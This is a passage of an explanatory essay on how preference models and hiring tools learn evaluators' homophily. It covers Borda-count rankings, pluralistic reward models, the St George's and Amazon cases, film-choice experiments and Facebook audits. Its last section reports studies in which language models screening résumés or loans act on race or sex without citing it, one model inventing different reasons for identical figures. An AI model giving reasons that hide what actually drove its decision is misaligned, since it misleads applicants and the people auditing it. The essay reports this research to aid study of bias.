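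The coefficient depends on the make-up of the pool.

| Share of choices made by evaluators from A | How often the pool picks the A candidate | Learned coefficient for A | Lead from averaging scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 54.6% | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 63.9% | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 73.1% | 1 | 1 |

These coefficients are exact for equally able candidates and shift somewhat when abilities differ. The first column refers to choices, not staff, so if a firm employs equal numbers from A and B but those from A conduct four-fifths of the interviews, the coefficient is still 0.57. The proportion of applicants from A doesn't matter here because each comparison has one candidate from each group. The preference is therefore not the baseline homophily that arises when most applicants resemble the interviewer.

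### What a balanced panel cancels

When the pool is split 50/50, the model learns a coefficient of zero, even though every evaluator is as biased as before. This is a benefit if the firm uses the model to screen applicants, because two equally able people get equal scores. But the zero coefficient is not evidence that the interviewers are fair. An auditor who tested only the model would find no bias, while a candidate's chance in a live interview would still be 73% or 27%, depending on who the interviewer was.

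The cancelled bias also makes ability seem less important. Suppose the B candidate is one point more able. If the evaluators considered only ability, they would choose her 73% of the time. With the match term, evaluators from B choose her 88% of the time and those from A 50%. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.80 points instead of 1. The model can represent the evaluators' disagreement only as noise, so it underestimates how much they value ability.

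A pool with equal numbers of evaluators from two groups can still teach the model a preference if one group favours its own more strongly. If evaluators from A add 1 point for a candidate from their own group and evaluators from B add 3, a 50/50 pool picks the A candidate 39% of the time, and the model learns a coefficient of −0.45 for A.

A panel can be balanced in one respect and uniform in another. If half the interviewers come from A, half from B, and all of them rowed, the background coefficient is zero but rowing gets its full bonus. Rivera found firms that seemed to want this combination. They put considerable resources into attracting applicants of both sexes and all races, yet looked for cultural sameness in the people they hired. Judy, a hiring manager at a law firm, proudly repeated a summer recruit's remark that the new associates were all different but had clearly been chosen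 for having the same personality. Balancing the interviewers at such a firm by sex and race might do little about the tastes they share, such as a liking for squash.

The arithmetic also holds only if people choose the same way regardless of who else is on the panel. The study of professorships in Italy and Spain gives reason to doubt this, since men appeared to become less favourable to female candidates once a woman joined the committee.

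Whether cancellation is desirable depends on whom the choice is for. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one chatbot user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, so a single reward function gives the two styles roughly equal scores and satisfies neither user. That is a failure because each user is choosing an answer for herself. An interviewer, however, is choosing a colleague on the firm's behalf, so the firm may be glad if her preference for people who share her background cancels out.

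### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that under any hidden context, such as the evaluator's identity, her errors or the instructions she was following, a preference model ranks options by *Borda count*, which it defines as the probability that an option wins a comparison, averaged over the options it could face. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

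The name comes from a voting rule in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the next-to-last gets one, and so on. Suppose five interviewers rank three candidates. Three of the interviewers rowed, and they rank Clara, also a rower, first, Felix second and Jonas third. The other two rank Felix first, Jonas second and Clara third. The table shows how often the candidate in each row beats the candidate in each column.

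| | Against Clara | Against Felix | Against Jonas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Felix | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Jonas | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Clara beats each of the others head to head, but a preference model gives Felix the highest score because everyone prefers him to Jonas. If Jonas had never applied, Clara would come first. The model's ranking of two people can therefore depend on who else was in the records, even if nobody's opinion of either has changed.

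In this case the Borda count works against the majority's favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures, along with smoothing away minority preferences and being open to manipulation. For example, the three rowers could get Clara to the top by pretending to prefer Jonas to Felix, which would cut Felix's average to 40%. An interviewer who knows that her choices will train a model has a similar reason to reject her favourite's strongest rival whenever he is compared with a weak candidate.

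Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss of minority preferences with a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the pupils who need the money. Mentioning the grant benefits users on average, but the Borda count depends mostly on how many people prefer each answer, not on how much they care.

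They also give conditions under which a preference model ranks options by average utility. The main one is that the variation due to hidden context is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. Random misjudgments by tired interviewers might meet this condition, but homophily doesn't, because an evaluator from A gives her bonus to every candidate from A. Without such conditions, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the averages, however much data it has.

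### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing a over b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability between 0 and 1. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, so the distribution can have any shape. In both, the spread is meant to reflect disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data.

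The spread can also warn of hidden context. The researchers calculate r², the variance of the options' mean scores divided by the total variance. A low value means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation. They tested this on chatbot data in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With the normal distribution, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value showed that the combined data mixed different criteria, although the researchers had not given the model the criterion behind each choice.

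They scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, a pessimistic estimate that penalises disagreement, and tested this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25% of cases. With pessimistic scoring, the rate was 20% for the version using normal distributions and 13% for the version using more flexible ones, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

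The effect on hiring depends on the version. In the 80/20 pool, 80% of evaluators give a candidate from A the one-point bonus, so the bonus has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. For a candidate from B, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is the same. Under the normal version, pessimism lowers both candidates' scores by the same amount, so A keeps a lead of 0.6. If the flexible version learned the true distributions, the lead would disappear. At least a fifth of evaluators withhold the bonus from each candidate, so the first percentile includes no bonus for either. But the flexible version isn't guaranteed to learn those distributions, because both versions treat the two scores in a comparison as independent even though a single evaluator's background determines both bonuses.

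Pessimistic scoring would also count against anyone who divides opinion, and would probably have cost the shy candidate whom Vishal championed his offer.

### Models with a term for the evaluator

If the records include the evaluator's identity, a model can represent the relation directly. LinkedIn did something like this for recruiters years ago. Ozcaglar, Geyik and colleagues (2019), in *Entity Personalized Talent Search Models with Tree Interaction Features*, describe a search system that predicts whether a recruiter will write to a candidate and get a positive reply. The log-odds are the sum of three scores:

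log-odds = global score + recruiter's own score + contract's own score

The global weights are the same for everyone, and each recruiter and each hiring contract also has its own set. In a three-week test in 2018, this system raised the share of recruiters' messages that received a positive reply within three days by 3% relative to the previous system. LinkedIn did not disclose the features, so outsiders cannot tell whether the recruiters' own weights tracked similarity. The test would not have revealed a problem, because it measured whom recruiters contacted and who replied, but not who did the job well.

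Learning a full set of weights for every evaluator takes a lot of data. Recent methods for language models need less because they learn a few score functions shared by everyone and describe each person by how much weight she puts on each function. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), one such system, LoRe (2025), can fit a new annotator from very few comparisons once it has learned the shared functions. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each person's few comparisons with unlabelled responses. The model predicts her preferences among these responses and then trains on its predictions. In hiring, if a model wrongly predicted early on that an interviewer likes rowers, training on that prediction could reinforce the mistake.

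LoRe does not allow negative weights, so with only one basic function it cannot represent two evaluators who want opposite things, as those from A and B do. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) drop this restriction in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* and split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. They tested both systems on artificial users who often disagreed about the same pair of answers. With one basic function, LoRe predicted 51% of new choices, about the same as chance, while their method predicted 89%. LoRe caught up when it had two functions, because one could be the reverse of the other.

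Eldagla and colleagues found that personal deviations made no meaningful difference to predictions about real people in two large collections of judgements on chatbot answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. Removing every personal deviation in the Community Alignment data changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Learning a new person's deviation from five comparisons made predictions about one point worse, and more data only made them as accurate as predictions from the shared weights. The method did recover artificial preferences that the researchers had added to the PRISM data, so it can detect sufficiently strong individual differences, but it might have missed weaker ones. People in the Community Alignment sample had supplied a median of 225 comparisons, far more than an interviewer who meets a few dozen candidates a season would provide.

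They also found that an error in LoRe's published code had inflated its results. The code put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the chosen ones, so LoRe learned to tell them apart by the punctuation. When they fixed the error, its accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

Even a perfect split between shared and personal weights does not separate merit from homophily. In the 80/20 pool, the weight on background A is +1 for evaluators from A and −1 for those from B. The shared weight is the average, 0.6, and the personal deviations are +0.4 for each evaluator from A and −1.6 for each evaluator from B. An analyst who discarded the deviations as personal quirks and kept the shared weight as the firm's common judgement would therefore keep the preference for A. Estimating the match term requires comparing evaluators' backgrounds with candidates', so the analyst needs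 to know each evaluator's background as well as her name.

If the firm keeps the deviations instead, the model reproduces each evaluator's own homophily, so recruiters from A and B each see candidates from their own group at the top of their lists. The model no longer treats similarity to the recruiter as a quality of the candidate, and users may prefer it. But when 80% of the recruiters come from A, equally able candidates from A still come first in 80% of the searches. LinkedIn's system also relies on the global score for new recruiters until it has enough data on them, and Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of existing users as a newcomer's ideal point. A new recruiter from B would therefore start with a list suited to the majority from A.

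Current work on hiring assistants adapts them more closely to the individual recruiter. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026), by Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues at LinkedIn, describes an assistant that infers a recruiter's priorities from the candidates she accepts and rejects. If she accepts someone who lacks a supposedly required skill, for instance, the assistant may infer that she is flexible about it. It keeps a separate memory for each recruiter and writes general rules about how she decides. The developers score these rules by how many of her later decisions they predict.

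The experiment tested the assistant on 30 simulated recruiters who cared about workplace type, location, skills, seniority and visa sponsorship. The rules shortened conversations by up to 39% compared with an assistant that had no memory. None of the simulated recruiters preferred people like themselves, so the experiment does not show how the assistant would interpret that preference. But a rule gets the same credit whether it predicts a recruiter's bias or her judgement. If she kept rejecting people from one region, the assistant could conclude that she had a strict requirement about location.

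It would help if she could see such a conclusion. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built preference models with dimensions named in plain English, and let people correct what the model had inferred from their choices. In two experiments with about 450 participants each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, the corrections improved predictions of later choices. But predictive accuracy would be the wrong test for a recruiter who disavows a criterion yet keeps applying it, because a correction that removed the criterion would make predictions of her choices worse.

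## What happened when systems were trained on such choices

St George's Hospital Medical School in London judged its computer program for admissions by how closely it matched the selectors' decisions. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and to make the choices more consistent. He studied how his colleagues chose, designed the program to do the same, and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

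The program gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or origin. Roughly 70% of interviewees got an offer, so up to about 40 of those applicants a year may have missed an offer, assuming they would have done as well as the rest.

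*A Blot on the Profession* says the program was "merely reflecting" bias "already in the system". Many staff didn't know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. Counting students would not have alerted them either, because about 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, and nobody knew the proportion among applicants. The editorial doesn't describe the selectors, so we can't tell whether they were favouring people like themselves or sharing a wider prejudice.

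Unlike Franglen, who wrote his rules by hand, Amazon's developers let their program find its own. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that from 2014 they built models that gave job applicants one to five stars. They trained the models on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral, but the public learned of this only in 2018, from people familiar with the project.

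Those people told Reuters that the system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the system neutral to the terms the company had found, but this did not guarantee that the system wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company had abandoned it by early 2017.

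The case is a famous example of learned bias, but the published account does not make clear what the models were predicting. If they learned to distinguish successful applicants from rejected ones, a mostly male archive would not lead to a penalty for women unless recruiters had also chosen women less often than comparable men. If the models instead rated CVs by their similarity to those in the archive, they could have favoured men because most applicants were men, even if no recruiter preferred them. The ratings were also close to random, so the system had faults besides bias.

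### A discount that grows with haste

Neither case lets us compare the evaluators' bias with the system's in any detail. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, made that comparison by collecting people's choices and then training systems on them. They expected people to favour their own group more when choosing in a hurry, and systems trained on hurried choices to be more biased as a result. Their model gives the probability that a person chooses an item s as

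P(choose s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s) × (1 − b × g)))

Here u(s) is how much the chooser values the item, and g is 1 if the item comes from the *out-group* (people unlike the chooser) and 0 if it comes from the chooser's own group. The discount b is larger in hurried choices than in unhurried ones. For an item with u = 1, the probability is 73% if it comes from the chooser's own group. If it comes from the out-group, the probability falls to 69% when b = 0.2 and 62% when b = 0.5.

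The formula gives the wrong result when u is negative, as it is for anything that people choose less than half the time. With u = −1.5, a person chooses an own-group item 18% of the time. A discount of 0.5 raises u to −0.75, so the person chooses the same item from the out-group 32% of the time, and the penalty becomes an advantage. This matters because participants in the experiments chose fewer than one item in five. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the score, as the match term in effect does, avoids the problem and keeps the idea that haste makes the penalty larger.

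Agan and colleagues call the values behind unhurried choices "preferences" for convenience, but accept that nobody can establish a person's true preferences. Their approach provides a circumstance that changes the bias but is assumed not to change the values, and inverse reinforcement learning needs such a circumstance.

### Choosing films against the clock

In the first experiment, 981 people recruited online each had to choose four films from 42 and would receive a link to watch one of them. The films appeared three at a time, each with a recommendation from a named stranger. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned the recommenders names that suggested a race and a gender. They counted a recommender as own-group if the name matched the participant's race or gender. Because the names were random, the films recommended by own-group and other recommenders were equally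 good on average.

About half the participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The others had five minutes, were warned that this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. One of them compared the experience to the stress of playing a Zelda video game. Participants took an average of 5.7 minutes without the time pressure and 3.8 minutes with it.

Unhurried participants chose a film 17.8% of the time when the recommender was from another group, and 1.4 percentage points more often when the recommender was from their own. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points. The hurried difference is statistically significant, but the unhurried one is significant only at the 10% level, and a regression in the same paper estimates the unhurried difference at 0.9 points. In log-odds, the match term is about 0.1 for unhurried participants and 0.2 for hurried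 ones, much smaller than the bonus of 1 in the example of the two backgrounds.

Haste therefore added about 0.1 of bias, assuming it didn't change people's values. The other 0.1 could reflect either a value or a bias that persists when people have time to think. For example, someone may expect to share the tastes of a reviewer of the same age and sex, even though these reviewers' names were unrelated to the reviews.

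The researchers then trained two systems to rank the films for each participant, one on hurried choices and the other on unhurried ones. Each was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the participant's age, gender, race, education, favourite genre and viewing habits; the film's rating and whether it was in the participant's favourite genre; and the recommender's race and gender. Because these inputs described both the participant and the recommender, each system could learn a preference for similarity directly, unlike the screening model described earlier.

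Agan and colleagues trained each ranker on 70% of the relevant participants and tested both on the same remaining people. The ranker trained on unhurried choices placed own-group recommendations about 1 place higher than out-group ones, and the ranker trained on hurried choices placed them 2.7 places higher. Both differences are statistically significant. So far the results agree with the theory, since the people who hurried were more biased and so was the ranker trained on their choices.

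The second experiment used 753 white men to make the two groups easier to define. But a name counted as in-group if it matched the participant's race or gender, so only names that suggested non-white women counted as out-group. These names made up about 15% of the recommendations.

| | Own-group advantage in choices | Own-group advantage in the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unhurried | 1.4 points | about 1 place |
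| Experiment 1, hurried | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Experiment 2, hurried | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

Neither gap in the second experiment's choices was statistically significant, though the data can't rule out gaps of 2.5 points without haste and 2.2 points with it. Both rankers still showed a statistically significant preference for the evaluators' own group. Haste didn't widen the gap in the choices, but it widened the gap in the rankings by 1.4 places. This fits poorly with the theory that a ranker becomes more biased because the people it learned from were more biased.

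A larger test of haste is under way or finished. Agan (2025), a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes two new studies of 1,600 white men each. The hurried participants get five minutes in one study and one minute in the other, because the researchers did not know how fast people must go before they feel rushed. Each study should be able to detect an effect of haste of 2.1 points, the estimate from the first experiment's regression, but could easily miss a smaller one. The registry entry, last updated on 18 July 2025, has no results. EconPapers' *Details about Diag Davenport*, updated in April 2026, lists the original study as a working paper from 2023.

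### Bias in the ranker but not in the choices

Agan and colleagues explain the second experiment partly by averaging. People's choices vary for many reasons that a ranker has no data on. Its predictions leave out this variation, so a small difference between the groups becomes easier to see. They illustrate this with a simulation in which an item's click rate is

click rate = 0.5 + 0.01 (if own-group) + x + z

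The ranker observes x, which has a standard deviation of 0.01, but not z, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers fit a linear regression to the simulated clicks, then test for a gap between the groups in both the clicks and the regression's predictions. With 1,000 items, the average p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one found if the groups did not really differ, is 0.030 for the clicks and 0.002 for the predictions.

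The simulation always includes a real gap of 0.01, so we can't use it to measure how often the method would find a gap that isn't there, but we can work this out. When a linear regression includes group membership, its average prediction for each group equals that group's average click rate, so the gap in the predictions equals the gap in the clicks. Only the spread within each group changes, falling from about 0.051 to about 0.010, and the standard error falls in proportion.

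But z also affects the averages. Suppose the groups don't really differ, but the own group's average is 0.002 higher by chance in a sample of 1,000. That gap is only 0.6 standard errors in the clicks, too small to suggest a real difference, but more than 3 standard errors in the predictions, where it looks well established. At the usual 5% level, testing the clicks would produce a false positive 5% of the time, and testing the predictions would produce one about 70% of the time.

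The researchers tested the experiments' rankers more fairly, on people whose choices were not used in training. But they trained each ranker only once, so the standard errors reflect how much its rankings varied among the people in the test, not how much the ranker itself might have differed if trained on another few hundred people. If a ranker had picked up an accidental pattern, it would apply that pattern to everyone in the test, and the result would still look precise.

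The second experiment therefore shows that the two rankers favoured the evaluators' own group, but it leaves open whether the men they learned from did. If the rankers' preferences were independent accidents, both would still favour that group one time in four. Training many rankers on fresh samples would help to settle this, since accidental preferences should favour the out-group about half the time. The source of the preference makes little difference to a rejected job candidate. A firm whose interviewers did not prefer similar people could still end up with a screening model that did, if it trained the model on too few decisions.

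### From 64% to every time

Their other explanation is that ranking magnifies small differences. The experiments can't measure this directly, because the gaps of 0.8 percentage points and 1.9 places are in different units. But the arithmetic is sound. Evaluators in the pool that is 80% from background A pick the candidate from A over an equally able one from B 64% of the time, and a ranker that sorts by the score learned from those choices puts the candidate from A first every time.

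If fifty equally able people from each background applied for ten interviews, all ten would go to people from A. The model has learned the pool's preference correctly, and the extra bias comes from sorting candidates by score. If the firm instead chose at random between one candidate from each background, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, it would still choose the one from A 64% of the time.

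Differences in ability reduce the effect. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution with the same average in both groups, the files reveal it accurately, and the ranker puts first whichever of two candidates the pool is more likely to choose. That is the candidate from A unless the one from B is at least 0.66 points more able. For pairs drawn at random, one from each background, the results are:

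| Standard deviation of ability | Pool picks the candidate from A | Ranker puts the candidate from A first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 82% |
| 1 | 61% | 68% |

Ranking therefore does the most harm where candidates are hard to separate on merit. This was roughly the case at the elite firms Rivera studied, where nearly everyone interviewed had already passed a demanding screen. A firm that used a ranker only to remove clearly weak applicants would see much less of the effect.

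People also tend to choose from the top of a list. In a third experiment, Agan and colleagues gave 757 white men five minutes to choose films. Some saw the films in random order, and the others saw them ordered by the ranker trained on the hurried choices from the second experiment. That ranker now placed own-group recommendations 8.3 places above out-group ones, about the same effect as a film being in the participant's favourite genre.

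Participants were 0.9 points more likely to choose an own-group recommendation when the order was random, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was 3.6 points (standard error 1.3) when the recommendations were ranked. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because the out-group loses once through people's own bias and again through the ranking. Part of the increase may come from the instructions, which told participants in the ranked condition that they would probably like the films at the top most. Recruiters using a screening tool usually believe something similar. If their firm later trained a new model on their choices, the model would learn from a larger gap than the original interviewers had produced.

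### The Facebook audits

To look for the same pattern outside the laboratory, the researchers audited two parts of Facebook in 2020. News Feed ranks posts, including those by a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, by 0.22 standard deviations on a simple index of nine questions. If haste produces bias, the News Feed ranking should be more biased than the friend suggestions.

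Users joined a video call, shared their screens and scrolled through the first 60 posts. They rated each post written by a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while a research assistant noted the poster's apparent race. Users also rated how familiar each of the first 60 suggested friends was. In India, the researchers defined the groups by religion, Hindu or Muslim, instead of race. The table shows the own-group advantage after adjusting for users' ratings.

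| | Users | Posts or suggestions | Own-group advantage (places) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, News Feed | 662 | 28,747 | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| US, People You May Know | 436 | 25,593 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| India, News Feed | 183 | 7,864 | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| India, People You May Know | 172 | 10,880 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A difference of one or two places is meaningful because News Feed followed users' ratings only loosely. In the US, when a user's interest in seeing a post was one standard deviation higher, the post appeared only 1.69 places higher, so sharing the user's race moved a poster's content up about as much as 0.7 standard deviations of added interest. Posts by people of the user's own race were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to be among the first ten. In India, there was no detectable difference in the first ten. American users rated own-group and out-group posts about equally,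 so the gap in News Feed doesn't match any preference they expressed.

For People You May Know, the audit found no bias in either country. The American data rule out an own-group advantage above 0.19 places, but the Indian sample was smaller and cannot rule out one as large as 0.84. The difference between the two products is also less certain than the table suggests. In India, the two estimates differ by 0.96 places, with a standard error of about 0.53 if we treat them as independent, so the difference could be chance. The American sample was two-thirds female and about 40% Asian, with an average age of 27. When Agan and colleagues reweighted it to resemble the US population, the News Feed gap stayed at 1.19, but the estimate for People You May Know rose to 0.35 with a standard error of 0.45, so the difference between the products was no longer clear.

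### Ratings, products and hidden code

Users might have hidden a preference for their own group when rating posts in front of a researcher. Agan and colleagues give two good replies. They say that users did not know what the study was about, since they asked 50 of them to guess and none mentioned race. They also say that to hide a preference, a user would have had to keep count of the ratings for each group over dozens of posts. Their third reply, that a wish to look unprejudiced should have affected both products equally, is less convincing. Users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but rated friend suggestions only by familiarity, and people have little reason to lie about whether a face is familiar.

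The different questions probably did not also hide a bias in People You May Know. They could have done so if users were more familiar with people from their own group and the adjustment removed part of the gap. Without the adjustment, however, the average position in the US was still 30.4 for own-group suggestions and 30.3 for the others. But the audit covers only the order of the first 60 suggestions, so these comparisons would have missed it if Facebook's system had kept out-group members from appearing among those 60.

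A friend's post and a stranger's profile differ in much more than how long people think about them. Facebook may promote posts from the people a user is closest to, who are often of the same race. The researchers checked whether relatives explained the result by asking 120 users how they knew each poster. Among posters who weren't family, the own-group advantage was still 1.16 places, with a standard error of 0.45, but those posters could still include close friends. Agan and colleagues accept that comparing the products doesn't isolate the effect of haste, so they rely on the film experiments to do that. The first experiment supports them, but the second found no effect of haste on people's choices.

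The researchers also could not inspect Facebook's code or find out exactly which behaviour had trained it. They point instead to a 2021 New York Times report on TikTok, whose formula for ranking videos combined predictions of likes, comments and viewing time. Letting a video play takes much less thought than writing a comment, and the formula did not appear to account for this. So at least one large platform did mix hasty and considered behaviour as their theory requires, but this is not evidence about Facebook.

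They suggest that platforms estimate bias from the difference between the two kinds of behaviour. A platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of content they click on more or less than their answers imply, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. Without such answers, it could compare a hasty action with a more considered one, but this would measure only how much more biased the hasty action is. To remove all the bias, the platform must also know or assume how biased the considered action is.

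A hiring firm could similarly compare its recruiters' decisions after a quick first look at a CV with their decisions after discussion. If a preference for rowers appeared only in the quick decisions, haste would be a likely cause. But Rivera's evaluators argued for people like themselves in meetings, with time to think and colleagues listening, and many considered this good judgement. Their preference would appear in both sets of decisions, so a method that looks for bias in the difference between the two sets would not remove it.

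## Unstated criteria when language models judge candidates

A firm without useful records of its own can still automate screening by giving a general-purpose language model the job description and the applicants' CVs and asking whom to interview. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies do this without adapting the model to hiring. The criteria then come from the model's training, first on human writing and then on people's ratings of its answers. Developers also train models on ratings from other models, so a criterion could pass from one model to the next without anyone choosing it.

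Language models are easier to study than interviewers in one respect. Nobody can repeat Hallam's afternoon with Owen changed to a fencer, but a researcher can give a model the same application twice with one detail changed. Many models also write out their reasoning before they decide, so the researcher can check whether that detail appears there. People often fail to name what influenced them, and a model trained on their writing may do no better.

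### The same application twice

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for "unverbalised biases", criteria that affect a model's decisions but that the model doesn't give as reasons. They use "bias" for any consistent effect on decisions, fair or unfair. First, a language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions by the model under test, and suggests criteria that might sway a biased judge. For each criterion, another language model writes two versions of many applications, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila", and the model under test decides on both.

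The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose that among 1,000 résumés the model interviews the woman but not the man in 70 cases, and the man but not the woman in 30. The effect is (70 − 30) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If sex made no difference, the 100 changed decisions should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

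(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

A value this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100,000. Testing 80 irrelevant criteria at the usual 5% level would produce about four apparent effects by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of criteria they test. With 80 criteria the limit is about 0.06%, and the example, at about 0.006%, is well below it.

The other condition is that the criterion is unverbalised, meaning that the written reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the changed pairs. A language model checks the responses for these citations. Merely repeating a detail from the application does not count as citing it, but raising the detail in order to dismiss it does. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 of the responses, and the model's labels matched theirs 84% of the time.

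The researchers tested seven models on loan applications, university applications and 1,336 résumés for a software job. The table shows the unverbalised effects in hiring, in percentage points. A range means that several versions of the same criterion passed the test.

| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for applicants presented as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
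| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

A dash usually means that the model mentioned the criterion too often to qualify, not that it was indifferent. Grok speculated openly about applicants' backgrounds. For one criterion related to race, it raised the subject in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The search can leave out even very strong criteria for this reason. Varying applicants' command of English in the hiring task changed the interview rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B favoured fluent English by 3.5 points but cited it in only 1% of the changed pairs.

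In one example from the loan task, the model also changed its reasons to suit its decision. A janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the figure as a sign of possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. Across 1,490 such pairs, applicants from ethnic minorities had a 6-point advantage, and the model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the pairs where its decision changed.

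Of the 52 effects found across the three tasks, 17 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The method used to calculate those intervals is designed for two separate groups of applicants, so it ignores the pairing that gives McNemar's test its power. To test the search on cases with known answers, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply particular biases, secretly in 40 cases and openly in 40. The search detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

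### Where the preferences might come from

In all three tasks, every unstated effect of sex favoured women and every unstated effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Employers have often done the reverse. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), the American field experiment that Arcuschin and colleagues use for comparison, found that résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. So the models are not simply copying historical discrimination.

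Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found the same preferences by hand, using the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues report that those earlier effects were larger (6 to 12 points) and shrank when models reasoned in writing first. Karvonen and Marks also traced such effects to the models' internal representations of race and sex, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the edited résumés caused them.

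None of this shows how the models acquired the preferences. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence. The models may also have learned the preferences from human writing, which includes many employers' and universities' diversity policies. In the admissions task, Grok sometimes argued that an applicant would add diversity.

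Researchers can investigate these criteria by comparing a model before and after the later stages of its training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, while a *post-trained* model has also learned from example answers and usually from ratings. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested both versions of ten open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age.

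Post-training made the models 1.1 to 1.5 points more likely to choose Black and female candidates. Two models accounted for nearly all of the shift on race. Gemma 3 went from a 7.1-point disadvantage for Black candidates to a 0.2-point one, and Granite 4 went from a 6.5-point disadvantage to a 1-point advantage. In both, post-training mostly removed a preference for white candidates. The average shift among the other eight models was close to zero, so overcorrection in post-training is a poor general explanation for any preference they had for Black candidates.

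The effect on age was more consistent. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates, and the average shift over all ten was 3.6 points. In Olmo 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the change came mainly from training on example answers, the stage that also most improved the model's selection by skills and experience. The model therefore seems to have picked up the preference for younger candidates incidentally while learning to choose better.

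These patterns may not hold for other models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared résumés that were identical except for the name and found that the direction and size of racial bias depended on the model, when its developers trained it, and the prompt.

### Hobbies on anonymised résumés

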